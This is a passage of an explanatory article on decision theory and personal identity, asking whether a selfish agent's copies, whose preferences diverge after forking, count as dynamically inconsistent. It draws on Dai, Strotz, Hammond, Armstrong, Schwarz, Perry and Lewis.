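# Whether a copy's changed preferences after forking count as dynamic inconsistency

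## A selfish agent before and after it is copied

In decision theory, an agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices carry out the plan it earlier ranked best. This condition is hard to apply when one agent becomes two. A selfish agent that expects to be copied has good reason to want the copies to share with each other, but each copy, once it exists, has good reason to keep everything. Whether this counts as dynamic inconsistency depends on whether the agent's preferences changed at the split, or whether it had a single preference throughout, "I want the most for me", and "me" now refers to someone else.

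The simplest example comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory. He gave it in a comment on his 2011 post *Where do selfish values come from?* on the forum LessWrong. An egoist is about to split into two copies. One copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the split, the egoist wants the chooser to give the other copy the 2 units, because it regards both copies as its own future. But the chooser is also an egoist and will feel only its own pleasure, so it takes the 1 unit. Dai concluded that before the split the egoist would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent.

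The chooser has learned nothing new about the sizes of the two rewards, since the original already knew them. The original also knew that one copy would have to choose, and could predict what that copy would do. The chooser even remembers hoping, before the copying, that the chooser would be generous.

### What the example takes for granted

In this literature, a copy is an agent that begins with all the memories and the whole character of the original. In a fork, two or more copies replace one agent and then lead separate lives, seeing different things and feeling different pleasures. No copy has a better claim than another to be the original. Nobody has forked a human being, so the cases are thought experiments. They are useful for distinguishing caring about oneself from caring about whoever will continue one's life, which always go together in ordinary life.

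To prefer one outcome to another is to rank it higher. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The number measures how far the outcome satisfies the agent's preferences, whatever those are, so an agent that cared only about the survival of a forest would have a utility function too. The numbers in the gift choice are units of pleasure because the egoist in that example happens to care about pleasure.

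"Selfish" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. A selfish agent cares only about itself, so it gains nothing from another's loss. One commenter under *Where do selfish values come from?* proposed a test: if everyone's actions stay fixed and only other people's welfare changes, a purely selfish agent's expected utility doesn't change. A spiteful agent would fail this test, and so would a kind one. The chooser in Dai's example therefore bears the other copy no ill will. If it could hand over the 2 units without losing anything itself, it would have no reason to refuse or to agree.

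Dai further restricted what he meant by selfishness after another commenter suggested that it is simply concern for the welfare of a particular individual. Dai said that this left something out, and that he meant concern for a particular individual "that happens to be myself". The difference matters once an agent forks. Suppose an agent called Paul cares about one particular individual, whom he can identify by a full description. If that description fits only copy A, then A and B will both want good things for A, and their preferences won't conflict. If each copy instead cares about the individual that happens to be itself, each will work for its own welfare. The gift choice requires this second kind of selfishness.

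### Dividing 100 units

In the gift choice, only one copy has a decision to make, and the gift doubles the amount of pleasure available. A slightly richer example has neither feature. Suppose 100 units of some resource will go to copies A and B, and each copy values its share at the square root of its size. The square root is a simple way to represent diminishing value. The first 25 units a copy receives are worth 5 to it, and the next 75 add only another 5.

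Before the fork, the original cares about both copies, so it adds their values. If A gets *a* units and B gets the rest, the original values the division at √*a* + √(100 − *a*), which is highest when *a* is 50. An equal split is worth 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14, while giving everything to one copy is worth 10 + 0 = 10. After the fork, copy A counts only its own share, so it values getting all 100 units at 10 and getting half of them at 7.07.

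| Units to A / units to B | Value to the original, before the fork | Value to copy A, after the fork | Value to copy B, after the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| 99 / 1 | 10.95 | 9.95 | 1.00 |
| 75 / 25 | 13.66 | 8.66 | 5.00 |
| 50 / 50 | 14.14 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

A ranks these four divisions in the reverse of the original's order. In the second row, if one unit moves from A to B, A loses about 0.05 and B gains 1.00. The original therefore gains 0.95 from the transfer, but A refuses to make it. B disagrees with the original in the same way, since its favourite division is 0 / 100. A and B have the same character and both remember wanting an equal split, but they now want incompatible things.

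The original's wish to share depends on the square root. If each copy valued its share at exactly the number of units in it, every division would be worth *a* + (100 − *a*) = 100 to the original, so it would be indifferent between an equal split and giving everything to one copy. Copy A would still want everything, so the fork would turn indifference into a firm preference, which is a smaller change than a reversal. An original wants its copies to share only if extra units are worth less to a copy that already has many, or if sharing itself produces a gain. The gift choice meets the second condition because the pleasure doubles when the chooser gives it away, so the original would want its copies to give even if value were linear.

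Adding the two copies' values together is also an assumption. It requires that the numbers for A and B lie on one scale, which is notoriously hard to establish for strangers but less so for copies that have just inherited the same tastes from the same person. It also requires that a second copy's welfare counts in full on top of the first's, which some people doubt. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, another post from the same circle of writers, describes an organisation that runs 100 identical copies of a simulation and can no longer pay for them all. It can keep one copy running for certain, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of saving none. Simple addition makes these options equally good, because each saves one copy on average. The post's author preferred to save one copy for certain and guessed that most people would agree.

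If the original averages over its copies instead of adding, every figure in its column of the table halves and the order stays the same. But an original that considered only its better-off copy would value 100 / 0 at 10 and the equal split at 7.07, so it would not want to share. Its gift choice would stay the same, because 2 units for the better-off copy still beats 1. The two examples concern an original that cares about both copies. One that identified with only one of them might not disagree with that copy at all.

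### Three ways to describe the change

Suppose A is the chooser in the gift choice. The two outcomes are "A gets 1 and B gets nothing" and "A gets nothing and B gets 2". The original prefers the second, and A prefers the first. Someone who describes the outcomes by name will say that the agent's values changed at the fork, because it used to care about A and B and now cares only about A. On this description, the fork resembles a conversion or any other event that changes what a person pursues.

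Under the rival description, A's values are the same as the original's, since both want as much as possible for themselves. Only the referent of "me" has changed. When the original thought about its own future, "me" referred to both copies, but when A uses the word, it refers to A alone. A commenter in the 2011 discussion used a comparison from computing to explain how a person can care about himself without carrying a detailed description of himself in his head. A file offset is a number that marks a position within a file, and the same number leads to different data on a computer that holds different files. Similarly, a person needs only a pointer to himself, provided the pointer is in the person it points to. The comparison also fits the fork, because forking an agent duplicates the pointer and each duplicate then points to a different individual.

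Another view is that the dispute is only about words. Anyone who knows that the speaker is A can infer "I want the most for A" from "I want the most for me", and so can work out the ranking by names. Under both descriptions, A will keep the 1 unit and the original hoped for something else. Those who think the dispute is substantive need to show that it matters which description is used, for example because an agent would choose differently under one than under the other, or because only one would justify some criticism.

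### How the question arose

The examples grew out of some twenty years of informal discussion, mostly on mailing lists and in forum comments. In an early one, the problem does not arise. Dai (2002), in a mailing-list message, imagined two copies, A and B, of a subject S. A's choice determines which of two televisions S wins, and B's choice affects whether S wins a stereo. Dai observed that this requires game theory, the theory of choices that interact, because two agents are deciding even though they are copies of one person. But he could also say that the copies have the same preferences, because the prizes all went to S and neither copy could gain at the other's expense.

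The conflict came up in 2009, in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *The Lifespan Dilemma*, which concerned gambles that trade a little of one's chance of survival for an enormously longer life. One commenter pointed out that if the value of a life grows more slowly than its length, an agent does better by forking and dividing the time between the copies. If the units in the table are years, one life of 100 years is worth 10, and two of 50 years are worth 14.14 in total. Another commenter was unsure that the value of copies adds up. Each copy, he argued, has only one stream of experience to look forward to, and any satisfaction he took in the others' existence could hardly match his own. He was told that this attitude would lead him to harm his copies for a smaller benefit to himself, and to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against himself. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players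 does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.) He replied that playing against a copy of oneself is not quite the same as playing against oneself.

Then came this question: if you know that you will fork and your copies will have to play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, do you now prefer that they cooperate? The later discussion has kept returning to it. The person asking found it hard to believe that anyone could say no. The doubter conceded that he had this preference, but asked why it should bind his later selves.

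In his 2011 post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai assumed that people are at least partly selfish and asked how to build selfishness into a decision procedure, given that nobody is born with a description of himself in his brain. He listed three designs for a selfish agent. The egoist in the gift choice has the one whose utility depends on its own perceptions. Dai originally objected that an agent with this design refuses to pay in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In the puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for money. On heads, it would have paid the agent a larger sum if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. A commenter remarked that the puzzle seems to have no right answer and asked whether Dai had any other objection. Dai replied with the gift choice, which he offered as a case where the problem is easier to see.

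In a 2022 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described his concern as narrowing from both copies to one, and judged the alternative wording equivalent. Dai replied in a comment that July. In September 2023, Dai put the point in its most general form at the top of a list of open problems in decision theory, writing that indexical values are not reflectively consistent. Indexical values are those an agent can state only with words such as "I" and "now", whose referent depends on who says them and when. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to change its values or its way of deciding. The egoist who faces the gift choice is not reflectively consistent, because it would rather become another kind of agent before the fork. Humans nevertheless seem to have indexical values, and Dai listed what to do about them as an unsolved problem.

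## What counts as dynamic inconsistency

The standard account of dynamic consistency comes from economics and treats the later self as the same person at a later date. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who must decide how much of a fixed stock of goods to use at each date, and who chooses the plan that looks best today. Strotz concluded that the consumer generally won't stick to this plan if he is free to reconsider it later, even if everything turns out as he expected, including his own desires.

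The reason lies in how the consumer weights the future. Strotz wrote the value of a plan, as seen from the present date τ, as

Value at τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) · *u*(C(t), t) dt

where C(t) is consumption at date t, *u* is the pleasure it gives, and λ is the weight for a date that lies t − τ away from now. Strotz's example was a glass of champagne on September 26. He might care about it especially because that day is his birthday, which is a fact about the calendar and belongs in *u*. Or he might care about it more or less depending on how far off it is, which belongs in λ. The birthday matters equally from every standpoint, but λ moves along the calendar with the consumer, so a plan that was best in January may no longer be best in September.

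The consumer is sure to keep to his plan only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as they approach. This requires λ to shrink by a constant proportion per unit of time, so λ(t) = *k*^t for some constant *k*. The consumer would then make the same decision in 1956 as in 1957 about how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958. Strotz called this the harmony case. Present bias is the best-known departure from it. The philosopher Edward McClennen remarks in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that the technical parts of Strotz's article mostly concern this special case of a wider problem.

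### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The economist Peter Hammond gave the wider problem a simple form in 1976. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells his example of a person who is thinking of trying an addictive drug:

```
Start ─┬─ abstain ───────────────────── no drug
       └─ try it ─── later ─┬─ stop ─── brief use, no harm
                            └─ go on ── addiction
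```

At the start, this person most wants to try the drug and stop in time, with abstaining second and addiction last. But once he has tried the drug, he will prefer continuing to stopping. His own act changes the ranking, whereas in Strotz's case the passage of time does. Hammond treated the two cases alike because the reversal of preferences causes the trouble in both.

A naive chooser assumes that every path through the tree is open to him. He tries the drug because his favourite outcome is to try it and then stop, but he changes his mind at the second choice and ends up addicted. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice. He predicts that he would go on, so he rules out "try it and stop" and abstains. A resolute chooser tries the drug and then stops because that was the plan, even though he would now rather go on.

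Strotz had already described the sophisticated policy, which he called consistent planning. He also described precommitment, in which an agent prevents its later self from departing from the plan or attaches a penalty to doing so. Ulysses did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship passed the Sirens. Strotz took his own university salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest.

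McClennen developed resolute choice, and two of his conditions help to explain what is unusual about it. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to accept at a later choice point exactly what it accepted for that point at the outset. Separability requires the agent to choose at each point as it would if the rest of the tree were a new problem. The person who has tried the drug would keep taking it if he faced that choice afresh, so he can stop only by violating separability.

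Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* objects that choosing against one's present preferences to honour an old plan seems to conflict with the notion of a preference. If the agent cares about keeping its commitments, its ranking of the outcomes should already reflect that. McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier reply, as the Encyclopedia's *Dynamic Choice* explains, that being rational means following whatever way of deliberating best serves one's concerns, and that an agent who sometimes sticks to plans does better than one who reconsiders at every step.

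### Four tests

Writers on these problems use "dynamically inconsistent" for several conditions that often occur together. The forum post *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, for example, defines a dynamically consistent agent as one whose future selves endorse her plans and carry them out. But future selves can do either without the other, so this section separates four tests.

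A *preference reversal* occurs when an agent ranks outcome X above outcome Y and later ranks the same two outcomes in the opposite order. This can happen even when the agent has no choice to make. For example, a prisoner who prefers one meal to another today and has the opposite preference tomorrow has undergone a preference reversal, even if the guards decide what he eats.

A *broken plan* occurs when an agent does not carry out the plan that it ranked best at the outset. The definition uses the plan ranked best rather than the plan adopted because a sophisticated chooser keeps every plan it adopts. The person who abstains from the drug has followed his plan to abstain, so Lotito counts him as dynamically consistent, but he ranked "try it and stop" higher and will never carry it out. The ranking is also more useful for the fork, where the original may have no choice to make and so may never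 adopt a plan. A definition of consistency that required only that an agent's choices fit some plan would rule nothing out, because every possible series of choices fits one.

A plan can fail without any preference reversal. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a man called Dean who wants, both today and tomorrow, to get a lot of work done. He would do best to go to bed early and work hard the next day, but he stays up late because he doesn't believe he will work hard tomorrow even after a good night's sleep.

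Under the third test, from AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, an agent is inconsistent between two times if, at the earlier time, it would give up some reward to restrict its choices at the later one. A naive chooser sees no need for restrictions, so it can count as consistent under this test and still break its plans. An agent can also count as inconsistent without being tempted by anything. Armstrong describes a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button and incurs a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. The robot has no interest in going to the red button, but it would still give up some reward to block its own path there, because the block lowers the penalty.

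The last test is whether the agent would change its own values if it could. An agent that would is not reflectively consistent, but it can still have a stable ranking of outcomes, as Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows. A billionaire offers a person a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She will receive the money in the morning whether or not she later drinks. By the afternoon she will have no reason to drink, and she can't form the intention at midnight because she foresees this. She would give herself a strong desire to follow through on her intentions if she could, although at every moment she ranks money without illness above money with illness, and both above no money.

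### A best plan that a rational agent would not carry out

In a blog post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes two properties of plans. A plan is rationally choosable if an agent whose options were entire plans could rationally pick it. It is rationally implementable if, at each choice point, the agent could rationally do what the plan requires. A plan can have one property without the other if the agent's values conflict from one point to the next. Schwarz argues that this can also happen when the agent's values never change and it learns nothing relevant along the way.

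Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, gives an example adapted from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A predictor always foresees the agent's decisions but cannot foresee how a fair coin lands. She has put $100 in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. An open box next to it is empty. The agent can take only the closed box, take both boxes, or let the coin decide. Before looking inside, the agent must also bet on whether she correctly foresaw how many boxes it took. Betting that she did wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she didn't wins $75 or loses $25.

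Schwarz analyses this with causal decision theory, on which an agent compares acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever it can't affect, such as the contents of the box. Suppose the agent could choose a whole plan, and leaned towards taking only the closed box and betting on the predictor. It would then be confident that the box holds $100 and that the plan will bring in $125. But with the box already full, taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would bring in $175, so the agent could not rationally settle on the first plan. The only plan it can rationally settle on is to toss the coin and bet against her, which is worth $75 on average. An agent that decides one step at a time knows that it will bet on the predictor after any deliberate choice of boxes, so it takes the closed box, bets on her and collects $125.

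This agent does not carry out the plan it would have chosen as a whole, and it does better as a result. Schwarz points out that it should decline to bind its future choices even if it could. It therefore counts as inconsistent if the test is whether an agent breaks its plan, but not if the test is whether it would pay to bind itself. The example relies on the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz prefers, in which an agent with several stable decisions takes the most profitable one. A more permissive version would allow the agent to carry out the coin plan. But his explanation, that an agent controls only what it does now and should treat its future acts like someone else's, applies more widely.

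### Changes of mind that do not count

An agent that changes its mind because of new evidence is not inconsistent. Suppose an agent learns E and from then on prefers X to Y. The change is consistent if the agent already preferred X to Y on the supposition that it would learn E. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this means that X already had a higher expected utility than Y under the agent's old utilities and its old probabilities conditional on E.

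Lotito describes an urn, taken from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, that holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Before drawing a ball, an agent might prefer $2 for certain to a ticket that pays $10 if the ball is white, because the ticket is worth only $1.10 on average. After drawing a white ball, it will prefer the ticket. This change is harmless, because before the draw the agent would already have chosen the ticket over the $2 for the case where the ball was white.

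Raiffa used the urn to show a change that is not harmless. At 8.55 the agent must announce which of two prizes it would take if it draws a white ball: $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. An orange ball pays nothing. At 9.00 the agent draws a white ball, and at 9.05 it takes its prize. At 8.55, choosing the certain million gives the agent an 11% chance of $1 million, and choosing the gamble gives it a 10% chance of $5 million. People with a common pattern of preferences, known from the Allais paradox, favour the gamble when they consider these overall odds but would take the certain million at 9.05. Drawing the white ball can't justify their change of mind, because the choice at 8.55 was already conditional on drawing one.

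Some changes of taste are harmless too, namely those in which the earlier self wants the later preference satisfied. A man who loves spicy food may expect to lose the taste for it by next year, and book a milder restaurant for then. He has always ranked a mild meal above a spicy one that he won't enjoy, so his ranking never reverses if the outcomes include what he likes at the time. The potential addict, by contrast, wants his later self to stop even if that self will crave the drug.

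### Two assumptions behind the tests

We can say that a ranking has reversed only if we can compare how the earlier and later selves rank the same outcomes. The standard tests therefore describe outcomes without "I" or "now". Strotz's plans assign amounts of consumption to calendar dates, and Schwarz expects choosable plans to be implementable only for an agent whose basic "uncentred" desires stay the same. An uncentred world is a complete way the world could be, and a centred world adds a marked individual and time, which stand for "me" and "now". If an agent always most wants the centred world in which "I" have everything, its ranking of uncentred worlds may change when "I" comes to stand for someone else.

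Describing outcomes in first-person terms would remove many reversals, which should raise some suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory discusses a similar move in response to the Allais paradox, where theorists make an agent's preferences consistent by adding its regret to the outcomes. The entry warns that this strategy could excuse any violation of the theory. The spicy meal shows that some redescriptions are legitimate, but describing the fork in first-person terms needs a justification beyond removing the reversal.

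The tests also assume that an agent has exactly one later self at any given time. In Hammond's tree, the person who chooses at the second point is the person who tried the drug, and nobody else has an equal claim to be his future self. Strotz loosened this identity by calling the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and comparing him to a family of brothers, in which the eldest living brother divides the income of an estate each year and then dies, leaving the next eldest in charge. Each brother cares about all of them but in different proportions, so each new head of the family may want to undo his predecessor's arrangements. Only one brother has control at a time, though, whereas a fork produces two successors at once, with equal claims and opposing interests.

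### The standing examples

When the outcomes of the gift choice are described by name, the chooser A reverses the original's ranking but B keeps it. The test for a reversal does not specify which of these two later selves to look at. If the outcomes are described with "I", even A shows no reversal. The original could not rank "the other copy gets 2", because it had no other copy before the fork.

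A's change of preference might be harmless learning, since A has learned that it is A, which the original did not know about itself. To count as harmless, the original would have had to prefer "A gets 1" on the supposition that it was going to be A. It is unclear whether an agent that expects to become both copies can make that supposition. It is easier to rule out a change of taste that the original accepts, because the original knows that A will want the 1 unit and still wants A to give B the 2 units.

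However the outcomes are described, the original ranked "the chooser gives" highest and the chooser keeps, so the plan is broken. This is inconsistent only if A counts as the original's later self, since nobody is inconsistent merely because other people ignore his wishes. A resolute copy would carry out the plan and hand over the 2 units, but it would have a weaker reason to do so than the addict has to stop. The addict who stops will enjoy better health himself, while A would get nothing in return unless benefits to B or to the original counted as its own. Gauthier and McClennen's argument for resoluteness appeals to the agent's own concerns, and A's concerns no longer include B.

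If the original foresees all this, the original would pay to restrict A's choice. By Armstrong's definition, that makes the original inconsistent if A's choices count as its own. Parents who buy a lock for the medicine cabinet also pay to restrict later choices, but they aren't considered inconsistent, because those choices are someone else's. Armstrong expects agents to be consistent only "outside of anthropics and game theory", and the fork falls under both exceptions. Anthropics is the study of how to reason about one's own place among observers, including copies of oneself.

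As Dai noted, the original also fails the last test. This result doesn't depend on either assumption, because the test concerns only what one agent, at one time before any copy exists, would do to its own values. But the person in the toxin puzzle fails the same test even though their ranking is stable, so the failure alone doesn't show that the original's preferences will reverse.

Dividing 100 units gives similar results with one exception. Here both copies reverse the original's ranking, because each prefers getting all 100 units to an equal split. If A alone controls the division, it will keep everything and the original's plan will fail. But if neither copy gets anything until both agree, they may well settle on the 50/50 split the original wanted, because their positions are symmetrical. The original would then have little reason to bind them or to change its values. A single later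 self with A's preferences would have no one to bargain with.

| Test | Gift choice | Division of 100 units | Assumptions behind a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ranking of the same outcomes reverse? | Yes for A, no for B | Yes for both copies, on different pairs of divisions | Outcomes described without "I"; for the gift choice, also that A is the later self to look at |
| Does the best-ranked plan fail? | Yes | Yes if one copy controls the division; perhaps not if both must agree | The copy in control counts as the original's one later self |
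| Would the original pay to restrict later choices? | Yes, if it foresees them | Yes, if it foresees that one copy will take control | The copy's choices count as the original's own |
| Would the original change its own values? | Yes, before the fork | Yes, if it foresees that one copy will take control | Neither |

These results are provisional because the table takes both assumptions as given. Describing the outcomes with "I" changes only the first row. The second and third rows depend on whether a copy is the same agent as the original, or close enough for its choices to count as the original's.

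## First-person preferences and wanting to win

The copy's preference reversal disappears if the outcomes are described with "I", but this could be just a convenient redescription. Using "I" would be better justified if people had wants that nobody could state without it. Several philosophers have argued that they do, starting from examples about belief.

### Wants that need the word "I"

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally Perry realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped to straighten the sack in his own cart.

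Perry stopped because he had come to believe "I am making a mess", and he argued that no sentence without "I" explains equally well why he stopped. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. The same is true of any other description of him. If Perry had seen himself in a mirror, taken the reflection for another shopper and thought "he is making a mess", his belief would have been about the right man, but he would have sped up to catch him. Perry therefore called "I" an essential indexical, a context-dependent word that no other term can replace. "Now" is also essential. A professor who has believed all day that his meeting starts at noon leaves his office only when he comes to believe that it starts now.

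Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extended the point to wants. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world that can be stated without "I". One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is. Suppose both also want exactly this world and no other. Each may still not care which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new want, but his ranking of worlds would stay the same.

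The same thing happens with more ordinary wants. Lewis borrowed Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac who is lost in a library and wants to find his way out. Some worlds contain two lost amnesiacs who both fit everything Lingens knows about himself, and only one of them gets out. Lingens wants to be one of the "winners" in such a world, not one of the losers. No ranking of worlds can express this want, because the winner and the loser live in the same world.

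### One function, several rankings

Centred worlds were designed to address this difficulty. Lewis took the idea from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who discussed a cat that wants to escape from a dog by getting onto a roof. If a world contains one such cat on a roof and another just like it in a dog's jaws, that world seems to be both what the cat wants and what it fears. Quine therefore marked a point in each world. The cat wants the worlds where the marked point lies in a cat on a roof, and fears those where the point lies in a cat the dog has caught.

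A first-person preference can then be written as a function u(w, c), which gives the value of a world w to an agent located at a centre c. A centre is an individual at a time. If we fix c and let w vary, we get an ordinary ranking of outcomes. Lewis thought that agents would assign probabilities and utilities to centred worlds instead of worlds, and that the rest of decision theory would stay the same.

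For the division of 100 units, a selfish agent's function could be

u(w, c) = the sum of √(units that *i* receives in w), over every *i* who continues c

Before the fork, both A and B continue the original. After the fork, only A continues A. If *a* is the number of units that A receives, the function gives these results:

| Centre c | Who continues c | u(w, c) | Best division (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
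| The original, before the fork | A and B | √*a* + √(100 − *a*) | 50 / 50 |
| A, after the fork | A | √*a* | 100 / 0 |
| B, after the fork | B | √(100 − *a*) | 0 / 100 |

A single function now produces all the rankings from the earlier table, which is precisely what it means to say that the preference never changed.

However, the function doesn't by itself show that A has kept the original's preference, because we could write one for anybody. If a man cares only about money until a religious conversion and only about piety afterwards, we can define a u that values money at every centre before the conversion and piety at every centre after it. If that were enough to make his values constant, nobody's values would ever change. Anyone who says that A has kept the original's preference therefore needs a reason to treat the selfish function as one attitude and the convert's as two attitudes joined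 together.

Lewis offers a possible reason. He thought a description of what someone believes or wants should characterise the state of their head, and in particular what that state causes them to do. One of his examples, also from Perry, is a madman called Heimson who believes he is David Hume. Heimson's head might match Hume's in every respect relevant to this belief. Lewis concluded that the two men believe the same thing, since each attributes to himself the property of being Hume, though only Hume is right. By this standard the convert's wants did change, because the state of his head changed. A copy's head matches the original's exactly at the moment of the fork, so the copy starts with the same wants.

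### Keeping the state and keeping what it is about

Some people who accept these examples would describe them differently from Lewis. The philosopher David Kaplan, in *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, distinguished two kinds of meaning, character and content. When Kaplan said "I was insulted yesterday" on 21 April 1973, the content was roughly that David Kaplan is insulted on 20 April 1973. The same sentence would have a different content if someone else said it, or if Kaplan said it on another day. The character is the constant rule by which "I" refers to the speaker and "yesterday" to the day before. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, summarises a character as a function from contexts to contents. A first-person preference is similarly a function from centres to rankings.

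"I want the most for me" therefore has the same character for A and for B but different contents, because A wants A to get the most and B wants B to. In his 1979 article, Perry made a similar distinction between the state a believer is in and what he thereby believes. All shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are in the same state, and we can expect each to look into his own cart. But each believes something different, because each belief is about a different shopper. Lewis agreed that Perry's account works as well as his own and objected only that it is more complicated. If we apply Perry's account to wants, A is in the same state as the original but wants something different.

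Perry also observed that people usually have to change their state to keep believing the same thing. Someone waiting for a noon meeting thinks first that it will begin, then that it is beginning, and then that it has begun, but throughout he believes the same thing about noon, that the meeting begins then. Rip Van Winkle, the man in the story who sleeps for twenty years, wakes up in the same state he fell asleep in, so he still thinks "I am a young man", which is now false.

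A copy is in a similar position. It keeps the state "I want the most for me", but because its circumstances have changed, it no longer wants the division that the original wanted. To keep wanting that division, it would have to move into a new state, such as "I want the two of us to share". Which kind of constancy matters is easy to see with beliefs, because Rip Van Winkle has ended up believing something false. A want can't be false, so the copy has made no comparable mistake, and it is less clear which kind of constancy a rational agent should aim for in its wants.

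### How a brain can point at itself

The file-offset comparison in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?* shows how an agent could have such a state without a description of itself. This works because the goal only has to be located in the individual it concerns. The commenter added that a stored offset still leads to the same data if someone moves the whole computer.

People are like the computer that someone moves. They travel and age, but "me" always picks out the same person, so it makes no practical difference whether they care about themselves as "me" or by name. The difference matters once a fork duplicates the pointer. Each copy still holds the same number, so the comparison favours the view that the preference stays the same, at least if the preference is the stored number and not the data it leads to.

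Another commenter asked what would happen if the agent were in the backpack of the person it was supposed to care about, or working for that person over the internet. A goal that pointed to whoever contained the agent would then point to the wrong individual. The same commenter asked about a selfish agent that writes an AI to look after it. This AI needs the agent's ranking of outcomes rather than its first-person preference, because an AI that wanted the most for "me" would look after itself. An original that wants its copies to carry out its plans has the same problem, because the fork gives them its first-person preference when they need its ranking.

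None of this requires anything like the word "I" in the agent's head. In a 2022 article, Perry says that many readers wrongly thought he claimed it does. His example is a man in a bar who sees a mug of beer, reaches out and drinks. The man learns by looking that there is a mug in front of him, and moving his arm brings it to his own lips, so neither step needs a special idea of himself. The same design works for anyone with eyes and arms, even though each person drinks from a different mug.

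### Two players who want to win

Two chess opponents can share a first-person preference. Suppose Nina plays White, Omar plays Black, and each wants to win. Let u(w, c) be 1 if the player at centre c wins in world w, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If Nina wins, the world is worth 1 at her centre and 0 at Omar's. They want the same thing in the sense that each wants "that I win", but no result can satisfy them both. Nobody would call either of them inconsistent, because the conflict is between two people and neither has changed their mind.

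Suppose now that Nina doesn't yet know which colour she will play, and the organisers propose a rule that would raise White's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, with no draws. If she cares only about winning, she has no reason to prefer the existing, fair rule, because her overall chance under the new one is ½ × 70% + ½ × 30% = 50%, the same as before. Once she learns that she will play White, she strongly favours the new rule. Learning her colour turns her indifference into a firm preference, as forking does when each copy values its share at the exact number of units in it.

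Nina does favour fairness beforehand if more than winning is at stake. Suppose a purse of 100 units either goes entirely to White or is divided equally between the players, and Nina values her share at its square root. Before the draw, an equal division is worth 7.07 to her, while giving everything to White is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average. After she draws White, giving everything to White is worth 10 to her and an equal division is still worth 7.07. She might therefore ask the organisers before the draw to fix an equal division, and wish they hadn't once she has drawn White.

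Nina's change of mind passes the test for harmless learning. Before the draw, she already preferred that White take everything, supposing she would be White. (Whether a copy that finds out it is A has learned something in the same way is a separate problem.) Her change also needs no first-person explanation. Throughout, she ranks outcomes by how much Nina gets, and she learns from the draw only which rule will give Nina more. Her centre moves forward in time, but the individual at it stays the same, and so does her ranking by names.

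### Where the comparison breaks down

After the fork, A and B are in the same position as Nina and Omar. Each wants the most for itself, and the conflict between them is not evidence that either is inconsistent. A might even be better able than Nina to understand the other side, since it knows from its own case exactly what B wants.

The accusation of inconsistency, however, compares A with the original, and the chess players are less helpful there because neither was ever the single predecessor of both sides. Nina never counted Omar's winnings as her own, so she gave up no earlier concern for him when she drew White. For a closer case, suppose that Nina forks on the morning of the match and her two copies play each other for the purse. Beforehand, she wants them to divide it equally. At the board, each wants the whole purse and remembers wanting the other to get half. The claim that nothing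 has changed is much less obvious here than it was with Nina and Omar.

In this version, both the individual at the centre and the number of people who continue that individual change. The meaning of "I" accounts for only the first change. Under Kaplan's rule, "I" refers to the original when the original speaks and to A when A speaks, but this doesn't explain why the original should care about A's and B's winnings. The selfish function covers this with its clause about everyone who continues c, which is an assumption about what it takes to survive. Without that assumption, "I want the most for me" would not lead the original to want the copies to share.

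Lewis does give an example of a first-person want that lasts through time. While he still had graduate admissions applications to read, he wanted the chore to be over. He expected to want the same thing the following Wednesday evening, when he would be sitting by the fire with the chore done, and to believe then that he had what he wanted. The want contains a tacit "now", as present bias does, and is satisfied on Wednesday evening but not before. So a want can keep its form over time while different facts satisfy it. But the earlier Lewis would gladly trade places with the later one, so the two don't conflict as the original and A do. Lewis's example therefore doesn't show whether a lasting want can excuse such a conflict.

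### Doubts about first-person attitudes

The argument so far assumes that first-person attitudes, which Lewis called attitudes *de se*, differ in kind from other attitudes. The philosopher Andreas Stokke separates two claims that sceptics have attacked. Essentialism is the claim that people need *de se* thoughts in order to act intentionally. Exceptionalism is the claim that *de se* thoughts force us to revise the usual account of what beliefs and desires are about. Exceptionalism matters more for the fork because it supports using centred worlds instead of ordinary ones.

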